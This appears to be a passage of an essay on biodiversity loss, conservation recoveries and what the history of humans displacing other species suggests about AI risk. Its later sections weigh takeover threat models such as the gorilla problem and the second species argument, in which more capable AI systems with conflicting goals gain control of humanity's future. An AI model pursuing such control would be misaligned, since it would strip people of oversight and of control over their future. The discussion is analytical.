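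The Natural History Museum compared protected and unprotected land in the parts of the world that matter most for water, food and other benefits to people. In 2020, intactness was 73.23% inside protected areas and 55.41% outside. Since 2000 it had fallen by 2.12 percentage points inside and 1.91 outside, and the museum concluded that nature was declining faster in protected areas.

That conclusion depends on measuring the decline in percentage points. Protected land started at 75.35% and lost 2.8% of its intactness, while unprotected land started at 57.32% and lost 3.3%, so protected land declined more slowly in proportion to its starting level. Neither calculation shows how well protection works, because the protected land might have declined much faster without it, or no faster. Like other measures based on land-use maps, the index largely misses hunting, and therefore any benefit from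 patrols against poachers.

### Steady numbers of species

PREDICTS compares different places, and its results differ from those of studies that follow the same places through time. Vellend and colleagues (2013) analysed more than 16,000 repeatedly surveyed plant plots, and Dornelas and colleagues (2014) analysed 100 time series on plants and animals on land and at sea. Neither team found an average decline in the number of species per site, though Dornelas's team found that the mix of species changed a great deal.

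The number of species in a place can stay the same even when most of the species unique to it disappear. For example, ten lakes might each have 20 species of fish, 15 that live in all ten lakes and five that live nowhere else, for a total of 65 species. If anglers then release the same five popular species into every lake, and these wipe out the unique ones, each lake still has 20 species, but the total drops from 65 to 20.

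Land use has a milder effect of this kind. Newbold, Hudson and colleagues (2018), in *Widespread winners and narrow-ranged losers*, divided the species in each of 445 surveys into three equal groups by the size of their range. The species with the smallest ranges were often 30% to 50% less abundant on land that people had altered than in primary vegetation, while the most widespread species were more abundant by a similar amount. The shift was strongest in the tropics. Changes in the number of species accounted for less than 2% of its variation between surveys, so a stable species count is very weak evidence that the original animals are still there.

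Keck and colleagues found that affected sites were, on average, about 6% more different from one another than reference sites were. This is unexpected if the same widespread species take over everywhere, which should make affected sites more alike. The likely explanation is the distance between sites, because human pressure in their study tended to make communities more similar over large distances and less similar over small ones. When farmers clear half of a valley, the valley gains variety because it now has field species as well as forest species. If farmers do this across a continent, the same field species spread everywhere and distant valleys become more alike.

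Replacement explains how species numbers can hold steady, but not why comparisons between places show a loss of species while records through time do not. Part of the reason may be that researchers seldom keep recording a forest's birds after it becomes a car park, so long records probably include too few sites where habitat was converted. Many records also start late, when some species may already be returning. Kuczynski, Ontiveros and Hillebrand (2023) also found that records through time are biased towards increases when the environment is changing, because new species can arrive quickly while the old ones take longer to die out.

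Comparisons between places can be wrong in the other direction. They depend on a farm having once had the same species as the forest beside it, which is not the case if farmers chose the better soil. They may also miss species that arrive as the climate warms, because those species can reach used and unused sites alike. The two kinds of study are compatible if converting land removes many species there, while most monitored sites gain about as many species as they lose. For displacement, the loss of the original species matters more than the net change in the number of species.

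### Trials of conservation

The same designs can test whether people can reverse the damage. *The positive impact of conservation action* (Langhammer et al., 2024) combines 665 trials from 186 studies, each comparing the results of a conservation measure with an estimate of what would have happened without it. The trials span more than a century, according to ASU News (2024). In two-thirds of them, conservation improved the state of nature or slowed its decline. Effective measures included controlling invasive species, restoring habitat, reducing habitat loss and creating protected areas.

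The two-thirds can include populations that shrank, as long as they shrank less than they would have without the conservation work. If rhinos fall from 100 to 90 in a reserve with patrols and from 100 to 40 in one without, the trial counts as a success. The figure also covers only projects with published evaluations. Those were probably better planned than average, and people who run a failed project have less reason to write about it.

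Extinctions are harder to study this way, because a nearly extinct species usually has no second population to leave unprotected. Bolam and colleagues (2021) instead listed birds and mammals that had come close to extinction, described the threats to each and the work done to save it, and asked experts how likely the species would have been to die out without that work. They concluded that conservation prevented 21 to 32 bird extinctions and 7 to 16 mammal extinctions between 1993 and 2020.

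Ten bird and five mammal species died out, or probably died out, in that period. Without conservation, the total would have been between 43 and 63, roughly three to four times as high. Nobody can check the experts' judgements, and people who work to save a species may overrate what they achieved. But it's hard to see how a species whose last members lived in captivity could have survived without conservation. Many of the species on the list are still very rare, so some of these extinctions may only have been postponed.

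### Large mammals that came back

The best-known recoveries are in Europe. Svenning and colleagues cite a review by Ledger and colleagues of how European wildlife has changed since the early 1960s. A population that increases by 16,000% reaches 161 times its earlier size, so a herd of 50 would grow to about 8,000.

| Animal | Increase | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| Beaver, Europe | over 16,000% since the early 1960s | limits on hunting, reintroduction |
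| European bison | over 16,000% since the early 1960s | captive breeding, reintroduction |
| Grey wolf, Europe | over 1,800% since the early 1960s | legal protection, more prey, abandoned farmland |
| Tiger, Asia | over 70% in 15 years | hunting bans, patrols, reserves |

Hunters killed beavers for their fur and scent glands until only about 1,200 were left in Europe and Asia around 1900. Governments restricted hunting, and conservationists moved beavers to rivers that had lost them. The European bison died out in the wild in the 1920s. Every European bison alive today descends from a few zoo animals, whose offspring conservationists began releasing in the 1950s.

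Wolves mostly returned by themselves. Small populations had survived in southern and eastern Europe, and they spread once laws restricted shooting and poisoning them. Farmers were also leaving the hills, and deer and wild boar, the wolves' main prey, had each more than quadrupled. These changes happened together, so the counts do not show how much each contributed. Svenning and colleagues emphasise another change, Europeans' greater willingness to live with large animals.

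Tigers are a more recent case. Pilcher (2026), in *WWF Living Planet Report 2026 reveals "rational basis for hope"*, reports that their number has grown by more than 70% in the past 15 years. The usual estimate for 2010 was about 3,200 wild tigers, so a rise of 70% would bring the total to around 5,400. India, which has most of them, banned tiger hunting in 1972 and then set up guarded reserves. Conservationists also reintroduced tigers to reserves where poachers had killed them all. Part of the reported increase probably comes from better surveys, which now use more camera traps and find tigers that earlier counts missed.

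### How far the recoveries go

WWF concludes, "Where people have done the work, wildlife has come back." This fairly describes these four animals, but it is less convincing as a forecast for wildlife as a whole.

Percentage increases look large when a population starts from almost nothing. If a species falls from 10,000 animals to 100 and then grows nineteenfold, as European wolves have since the 1960s, it reaches 1,900 and is still 81% below its original number. Whales have also recovered only partially since most commercial whaling ended. The rarest animals add little to the total mass of wild mammals. Ten thousand bison averaging 500 kg would weigh 0.005 Mt, while the total mass of wild land mammals has fallen by about 30 Mt since 1850. Deer and wild boar add far more, but in some places they have become so numerous that people call for culls.

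Most of the recoveries are in richer places, including Europe, North America, Japan and Australia. Svenning and colleagues contrast these recoveries with the continuing loss of large animals in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. They calculate that about 47% of living mammal species weighing 10 kg or more are threatened. Newbold and colleagues projected a similar pattern in 2015. If farming kept expanding quickly, a typical site in most European and North American countries would gain species by 2095, while the heaviest losses would be in sub-Saharan Africa and Southeast Asia.

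However, a country does not have to be wealthy for its wildlife to recover. Tigers increased in countries much poorer than Germany or France, and Pilcher adds that many African elephant populations are stable or growing. De Palma and colleagues found no clear link between economic growth and changes in intactness in tropical countries from 2001 to 2012, though they warn that poor data on plantations could have hidden one.

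Richer countries may also have made room for wildlife by importing food. Suppose a country abandons 1,000 km² of farmland and buys the same crops from a place where yields are half as high. Farmers there need 2,000 km², so the world has less wild land than before, even though deer and wolves return to the abandoned fields. *Consistent global dataset on biodiversity intactness footprint of agricultural production* (Nguyen, Vačkářová and Weinzettel, 2025) attributes biodiversity losses from farming to consumption at home and abroad, which makes such a shift plausible.

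But trade of this kind does not show that Europe's recoveries caused clearance elsewhere. Some European farmland fell out of use because higher yields made it unnecessary, which did not push farming abroad. The objection is strongest for animals that returned because farmers left, and it hardly applies to beavers, which came back mainly because people stopped killing them and moved them to new rivers.

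Recoveries that depend on restraint can also be reversed. In 2025 the European Union lowered the wolf's legal status from strictly protected to protected, which gives member states more freedom to allow hunting.

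## What the record says about large differences in capability between species

The European Union could weaken the wolf's protection because the future of Europe's wolves now depends on human decisions. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) fear that humanity's future could likewise come to depend on the decisions of more capable machines, and cite the history of wild animals as evidence. The simplest way to use that history is to calculate a base rate, but the result can be anything from 0% to over 90%, depending on which outcome is counted, which species are included and how long a period is covered.

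### One record, several base rates

| Question | Cases | Base rate |
|---|---|---|
| How many megaherbivore species died out before the year 1000? | 46 of 57 | 81% |
| How many of the surviving megaherbivores have died out since? | 0 of 11 | 0% |
| How many mammal species of all sizes have died out since 1500? | 113 of about 6,000 | 2% |
| How many surviving large mammals have genomes that indicate a long decline? | 126 of 139 | 91% |
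| How many monitored vertebrate populations have shrunk since 1970? | about half of 35,803 | 50% |

Much of the gap between the 81% and the 2% comes from the different lengths of time they cover, rather than from different levels of danger. If species die out at a constant rate r, the share that survives for t years is e^(−rt). Eleven of 57 megaherbivore species survived the last 50,000 years or so, which makes r equal to ln(57/11) ÷ 50,000, or about 33 extinctions per million species-years (E/MSY). The rate for all mammals since 1500 is 38 E/MSY. At that rate, a typical mammal species has a 0.4% chance of dying out within a century and a 32% chance within 10,000 years.

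A constant rate is a simplification, because many extinctions came in bursts after people arrived. Spreading the megaherbivore losses over 129,000 years, the full period of the species list, would lower their rate to 13 E/MSY. The survival of all 11 remaining megaherbivores is weak evidence that they are now safe, because even at 33 E/MSY, 11 species have about a 70% chance of getting through 1,000 years without a loss.

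The share of monitored populations that shrank is also hard to interpret, because about as many would shrink as grow if populations changed only by chance. In the Living Planet Index, 50% shrank and 43% grew, which is close to an even split. How far populations fell is better evidence of displacement than how many fell.

These figures suggest that a weaker species is fairly likely to survive the next hundred years but much less likely to keep its numbers. The total mass of wild land mammals has fallen by about 60% since 1850 alone.

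### What counts as a separate case

The table treats every species as a separate trial, although all of them met the same dominant species, modern humans. If modern humans had never left Africa, most of the 46 extinct megaherbivores might have survived.

People first reached Australia and New Guinea, North America, South America, Japan, the Channel Islands of California, Sardinia, the Caribbean, New Caledonia, Madagascar and New Zealand at very different times, so these arrivals come closest to a repeated experiment. All ten places lost large animals, though in Japan and perhaps Madagascar the main losses came thousands of years after the first people. Svenning and colleagues report that in places where no earlier human relatives had lived, well-dated extinctions always happened around or after the arrival of modern humans.

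Laplace's rule of succession estimates a rate from a few cases. If an outcome occurred in s of n trials, its estimated chance of occurring in the next is (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Ten losses in ten arrivals give 11 ÷ 12, or 92%. But the arrivals were not fully independent. If the ten contain only as much information as three independent trials, the estimate falls to 80%, and if only as much as one, to 67%. The rule assumes that, before any trials, every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely, so with one trial the estimate comes mostly from that assumption.

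The 92% covers only the loss of some of the largest animals in a place that people had just reached. Most small species survived. Researchers also tend to study islands that had large animals and where bones have lasted, which could make the pattern look more regular than it was.

A much wider reference class would include every pair of species in which one is more intelligent than the other. The research group AI Impacts, in *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, gives the example of elephants, which are far more intelligent than moths but do not seem to dominate them. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, add that less intelligent species have caused the extinction of more intelligent ones. For example, the spread of land plants in the Late Devonian period, more than 350 million years ago, changed the atmosphere and may have helped to wipe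 out three-quarters of all species, many of them animals. Richards and colleagues know of no case in which a species other than humans drove a less intelligent one extinct, so the base rate in this class is close to zero.

That class is too wide because it includes pairs such as elephants and moths, which want few of the same things. But limiting it to cases of capability asymmetry makes it too narrow, because capability asymmetry includes a large gap in the power to win conflicts over resources, so the weaker side loses most of those conflicts by definition. The base rate is therefore high, but it doesn't show which abilities lead to that power, or whether a machine with some of those abilities would have it.

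### Neanderthals and other humans

The animals closest to modern humans in ability were other humans. At least four other kinds lived within about the last 150,000 years: Neanderthals in Europe and western Asia, Denisovans further east, and two small species on islands in Indonesia and the Philippines. All four had probably disappeared by about 30,000 years ago, but only the Neanderthals left enough dated remains to compare their disappearance closely with the spread of modern humans.

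Neanderthals had brains about as large as those of modern humans, used fire and hunted very large animals. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, a few thousand years after modern humans began to spread through Europe. Researchers disagree about the cause. Modern humans may have taken the best hunting grounds, brought diseases or killed Neanderthals, although nobody has found clear evidence of widespread killing. The climate was also swinging sharply, and Neanderthal genomes indicate that they lived in small, isolated, heavily inbred groups, which might have died out even without a competitor.

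Neanderthals and modern humans also had children together. Most people with ancestry from outside Africa carry about 1% to 2% Neanderthal DNA, so the Neanderthals disappeared partly by being absorbed into a larger population.

Modern humans could have replaced a region's earlier residents with an advantage too small for anyone at the time to notice. Suppose newcomers make up 10% of a region's people and their numbers grow 5% faster per generation than those of the residents. The ratio of newcomers to residents starts at 1 to 9 and grows by 5% each generation, so it reaches 99 to 1 after about 140 generations, or 3,500 years.

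Modern humans did not always displace Neanderthals. Modern humans lived in the Levant around 100,000 years ago, and Neanderthals lived there after them. If modern humans later had a decisive advantage, it probably came from larger numbers, better tools or wider contacts between groups, since their brains had hardly grown by then. Svenning and colleagues explain the extinction of large animals in a similar way. Earlier humans were capable hunters, but only modern humans, with their denser populations and more developed culture, caused severe extinctions over wide areas.

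Overlap with human needs may have mattered as much as the gap in ability. Neanderthals, who died out, hunted the same animals and sheltered in the same caves as modern humans. Chimpanzees, which are much less capable than Neanderthals were, ate mostly fruit in tropical forests and survived.

### Whether greater capability brings greater loss

If a wider gap in capability causes greater losses, animals should have suffered most where people had the greatest advantage. The pattern across continents seems to fit. Losses of large animals were moderate in Africa and southern Asia, where these animals had long lived alongside human ancestors. Losses were almost total in Australia and New Guinea, where modern humans were the first members of the human lineage to arrive.

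However, the people who reached Australia were probably no better armed than those who stayed in Africa. The gradient therefore reflects how unprepared the animals were more than how capable the hunters were. African animals may have become warier or faster to breed over a long period of hunting, and diseases that had evolved alongside humans may have kept human numbers down there.

Africa may also have lost its most vulnerable species earlier. The largest tortoises disappeared there first, then from mainland Eurasia, later from Australia and the Americas, and last from many islands. Africa's sabre-toothed cats were gone by about 800,000 years ago. Such losses might go back two to four million years, and researchers disagree on whether climate or early human relatives caused them. If human relatives did, counting losses only from 50,000 years ago makes Africa look safer than it was.

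Changes over time are a more direct test, because human capability grew greatly while the species stayed the same. If wild land mammals weighed 200 Mt before the prehistoric extinctions, they lost three-quarters of their mass in roughly 50,000 years, and then 60% of the remainder in the 170 years after 1850. The average rate of loss was about 0.003% a year in the first period and 0.5% in the second, nearly 200 times as high. If the starting mass was 800 Mt, the recent rate would still be about 100 times as high. Some prehistoric losses, such as that of the moa, were very fast, but the averages are good evidence that industrial societies displaced animals faster than earlier societies did.

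Most of the total loss on land came before industry. People with stone-tipped weapons may have killed off most of the largest land mammals, whether or not changes in climate contributed, so wiping out large, slow-breeding animals on land seems to take little technology. Large whales in the open ocean were mostly out of reach until the nineteenth century. Further gains in capability matter most when they bring new animals within reach.

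This could help explain why recorded extinctions slowed after about 1900 even as human power kept growing, though conservation probably played a part too. Greater power also gave people substitutes for animal products, but these did not always protect the animals. Kerosene began to replace whale oil in lamps in the 1860s, yet whalers killed far more whales in the twentieth century, when factory ships made hunting easier and manufacturers used the oil in margarine and soap.

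Human capability predicts how quickly and widely people displace animals better than it predicts how many species go extinct. The number of extinctions also depends on what people want and which animals are left.

### Animals that increased

Some animals gained from human dominance. Deer and wild boar have multiplied in Europe, and descendants of wild boar and domestic pigs now run wild across much of the Americas. House mice, rats and city pigeons are commensals, animals that live alongside people and feed on their crops or waste. Mice and rats travelled on ships to islands they could never have reached alone. People did not intend most of these gains and have worked hard to reverse some of them.

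Livestock gained the most. The last wild aurochs, the ancestor of domestic cattle, died in Poland in 1627, but its descendants now weigh about 20 times as much as all wild land mammals. The wild dromedary camel also disappeared while the domestic form thrived. Judged by numbers, the aurochs lineage has done extremely well, but it can also be counted as an extinction because no aurochs is left living as its ancestors did.

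Animal numbers are a poor measure of welfare, meaning how well an animal's life goes for the animal itself. If a farmer doubled the number of hens in a shed, total animal mass would rise whether or not any hen benefited. Cattle can live for 15 to 20 years, but farmers usually send beef cattle to slaughter before they are three. Chickens can live for several years, but those raised for meat often live about six weeks, many of them in crowded sheds. Still, some farm animals are better fed and safer from predators than their wild relatives, so a low number of wild animals does not prove that the average animal is worse off.

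A cow in a spacious field may be healthy and comfortable but have little freedom, because people decide where she goes, which bull she mates with and when she dies. Wild deer choose their own mates and food, though people often control their numbers through hunting rules. Rats have more freedom than either because people have failed to control them.

Species that gain from being useful to humans can also lose those gains. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915, most of them working animals. By 1960, after tractors and lorries had replaced them, about 3 million were left. Owners had stopped breeding animals they no longer needed, though nobody had set out to get rid of horses.

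### The gorilla problem and the second species argument

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the name "gorilla problem" to the question of whether humans can keep their "supremacy and autonomy" in a world with substantially more intelligent machines. AI Impacts quotes this definition from his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* quotes a passage in which Russell recalls that the ancestors of gorillas accidentally gave rise to the human lineage around ten million years ago, and asks how gorillas would feel about this now.

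Russell's definition of the gorilla problem concerns control, which none of the base rates above measures. Mountain gorillas have increased from about 250 in the early 1980s to more than 1,000, thanks to guards, vets and money from tourists. This is a recovery by any population index, but the gorillas live in parks whose boundaries people draw. If the outcome is loss of control over one's future, the base rate among large land animals is close to 100%, because people could wipe out almost any of them. Extinction statistics can therefore make the gorilla problem look either too weak or too strong.

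Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, developed the second species argument in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can handle a wide range of intellectual tasks. Ngo's argument has four steps:

1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. These AIs will be autonomous agents with long-term, large-scale goals, because many kinds of training reward the pursuit of goals and some of those goals will grow in scope.
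3. By default, the goals will conflict with what people want, because human wishes are complex and the tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate.
4. AIs with such goals would gain control of humanity's future.

The history of animals is mainly relevant to the fourth step. It shows that one species can gain control over all the others without their consent, and often without hostility. It is not evidence that people will build such AIs or that the AIs' goals will conflict with human goals.

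In *Gentleness and the artificial Other*, Carlsmith (2024) condenses the argument to two lines: AGIs would be like a second advanced species, more powerful than humans, and that is scary. As in 2021, Carlsmith does not consider the comparison airtight but finds it useful for building intuition. Carlsmith adds that chimpanzees should have been careful about inventing humans.

AI Impacts also gives the objection that humans may owe their dominance less to individual intelligence than to culture, which lets people share knowledge, store it and build on it. The record supports this, since the whalers of 1950 had much the same brains as the people who first reached Australia, but also had engines, explosives and thousands of years of accumulated knowledge. The worry about AI remains even if culture matters more, because AI systems can also exchange information, and developers can copy a trained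 system thousands of times. *How to Avoid the Fate of the Gorilla* (Cocke, 2026) likewise attributes human power over gorillas to coordination as well as intelligence.

Brock (2026) objects in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* that the gorilla comparison evokes helplessness without showing which of a machine's abilities would make people helpless. A system can be better at tasks without being more intelligent in general, and neither establishes that it has aims of its own. Anyone who uses the comparison should say what the machine could do and how that would give it power over people who resist. This is a fair criticism of the short version of the argument, but Ngo tries to supply those steps in the longer version, so a critic has to dispute them one by one.

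Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, asks in an interview quoted in *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning* how many examples people know of a less smart thing controlling a much smarter one. Nature has some partial examples. A cuckoo chick gets a pair of warblers to feed it, and the parasite *Toxoplasma* makes infected rats less afraid of cats. But each of these tricks exploits one weakness and took a very long time to evolve, so they offer little guidance on how to control a new kind of mind.

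Hinton's favourite example is a baby that gets its mother to care for it. In August 2025 he proposed that companies give AI "maternal instincts", so that it would want to protect people rather than gain power over them, according to Fortune (2026). Maternal care is evidence that a more capable being can serve a helpless one. But it evolved over millions of years because parents who cared for their young left more descendants, whereas developers would have to produce something similar on purpose.

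### AI systems are made by people

People build and train AI systems, whereas gorillas had no say in how humans developed. Carlsmith makes the same point about a related comparison between AI and aliens on their way to Earth, noting that people get to build the aliens. Russell proposes using this advantage to build machines that are uncertain about their true objective. Such a machine would have a reason to ask for guidance and accept correction, because people might have information about the objective that it lacks.

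The closest animal parallel to shaping an AI's goals is domestication. People turned wolves into dogs by breeding the animals that behaved as people wanted, so one species can shape what another wants. But breeders had thousands of years, could remove any dog that turned dangerous, and were always far more capable than the dogs. There is no known example of a species shaping the aims of a more capable one. Ngo answers the objection by arguing that present methods of shaping an AI's goals are inadequate, which is a claim about engineering that animal history cannot settle.

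Richards and colleagues give another reason why AI's relationship to humans differs from humans' relationship to other animals. They list three ways one species can drive another extinct: competing with it for resources, hunting it, or changing its environment. They argue that none of these applies to AI at present, and that a superintelligent system would want to preserve people because it depends on them for electricity, chips and raw materials, much as people depend on plants for oxygen.

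The record gives reason to doubt that a species is safe because a more capable one depends on it. The first Americans seem to have lived mainly on megaherbivores, yet these animals died out, perhaps largely because of hunting. This dependence may have made matters worse, because it gave people a reason to keep killing the animals. However, a superintelligence might plan further ahead than these hunters, who could not count all the mammoths in North America or stop other bands from hunting them.

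The protection would also last only as long as the AI depended on people. Richards and colleagues accept that if mining, power plants, chip factories and shipping were all fully automated, a superintelligent AI might decide that people were a drain on resources. They consider this prospect distant and think people would have many chances to intervene. Their 2023 argument therefore becomes weaker as automation advances, which is a reason to watch how far it goes.

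Extinction seldom results from a battle for dominance between two species, but this is less reassuring than some suggest. Farmers displaced most of the animals on their land because they wanted fields, often without any wish to harm the animals. If AI systems ever competed with people for land or energy, they would not need to be hostile to displace people.

### Bargaining and law

People can also negotiate, which no wild animal can do. Writers who expect AI to take what it wants sometimes say that humans do not trade with ants. Grace (2023) argues that this is because ants cannot negotiate, not because they have nothing to offer. Ants could do many things people would pay for, such as cleaning inside pipes, chasing other insects off crops or leaving a house when asked. People cannot get this work by force, because force can only kill the ants.

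Grace's rough calculation suggests that people could hire ants to clean cheaply. A million ants eat about 2 kg of food a day, which would cost around $3 as sugar, so $5 might persuade them to work. A colony of meat ants can strip a 1.5 kg carcass in about three weeks, or roughly 70 grams a day. A small cafeteria probably has less than 50 grams of crumbs on its floor each day, so the colony could clean it for $5, while light cleaning by a person costs about $35 an hour. People don't make this trade because they cannot explain the offer to ants, and ants may be unable to remember or keep an agreement. AI systems can already talk with people, so the main obstacle to trading with ants would not prevent trade between AI systems and people.

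The argument is good evidence that ants are a poor comparison, but weaker evidence that people would do well out of trade with AI. People still can't do much of what ants do, but Grace accepts that AI might eventually do everything humans do. At that point humans could offer little except to stay out of the way. The horses of 1915 could understand and carry out instructions in return for feed, and they were still replaced once machines did the work more cheaply. Trade protects the weaker side only if what it offers is worth more than the resources it uses.

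People can also make laws, and differences in power between groups of people do not have to end in extinction. AI Impacts notes that powerful countries today arguably control weaker ones but do not wipe them out, and that most colonised countries eventually became independent. But colonised peoples had the same basic abilities as their rulers, could learn to use the same weapons and institutions, and could win supporters among the rulers' own citizens. Some smaller peoples, including many in the Americas and Australia, also suffered terrible losses before any law protected them.

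Animals have legal protection too, but only because people chose to give it, and they can take it away, as they partly did with the wolf. Law would protect humans better if they helped to write it and could still enforce it. That is a strong reason to agree on rules before any large gap in capability opens, which gorillas never had the chance to do with humans.

### Concern for other species

Growing concern for animals has led conservationists to save species that earlier generations would have let die out, and governments to protect many animals that bring no profit. If people became kinder to weaker species as they became richer and more capable, perhaps AI would too.

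Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in a 2025 book that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. In *Won’t AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, a supplement to the book, they reply to the hope that an AI would preserve humans as people try to preserve nature. They mainly argue that the wish to preserve nature is peculiar to human minds, and that an AI would probably end up with strange desires of its own. They also doubt that such a wish would help. People rally to save pandas, but the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog died out with little public notice. Many people would also like to change nature, for instance by making parasites that eat their hosts alive cause less pain. An AI that wanted to preserve humans might likewise alter them, perhaps by removing loneliness or music.

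The record supports the view that people care more about some species than others. The best-known recoveries are those of large, attractive mammals and whales, while specialists have barely looked for most insects and snails. People often put other interests ahead of even popular animals. Conservationists spent more than a billion dollars on orangutans between 2000 and 2019, but all three species are still declining.

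The same facts also allow a more hopeful reading. People often let animals decline because protecting them means giving up land, timber or food, and a much more capable AI might give up very little by leaving people alone on one planet. Even a weak preference for human survival could then be enough. But the AI would need to have that preference, and the history of a single species that evolved among social animals is weak evidence about what an artificial mind would want.

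### Superior use as a justification

In a better-use argument, people claim that whoever can make more valuable use of land or other resources has the stronger right to them. European colonists used such arguments to take hunting grounds from indigenous peoples, and people can use them to defend turning forests into farms. If better use justified taking land from animals, it would also justify a more capable AI taking it from humans. Some people come close to accepting this. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, has asked whether it would be so bad if AIs replaced humanity, since humans succeeded many predecessors, as quoted in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities*, another supplement by Yudkowsky and Soares. In Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Sutton adds that most species go extinct eventually. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a superintelligence might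 not be conscious and might fill the universe with nothing of value, so greater capability would not guarantee better use. Others reject the premise because a being's interests may count no matter how well another could use its land. Measurements of displacement, such as a fall from 200 Mt to 20 Mt, cannot settle this dispute because they show only how much people took from wild animals, not whether they had a right to take it.
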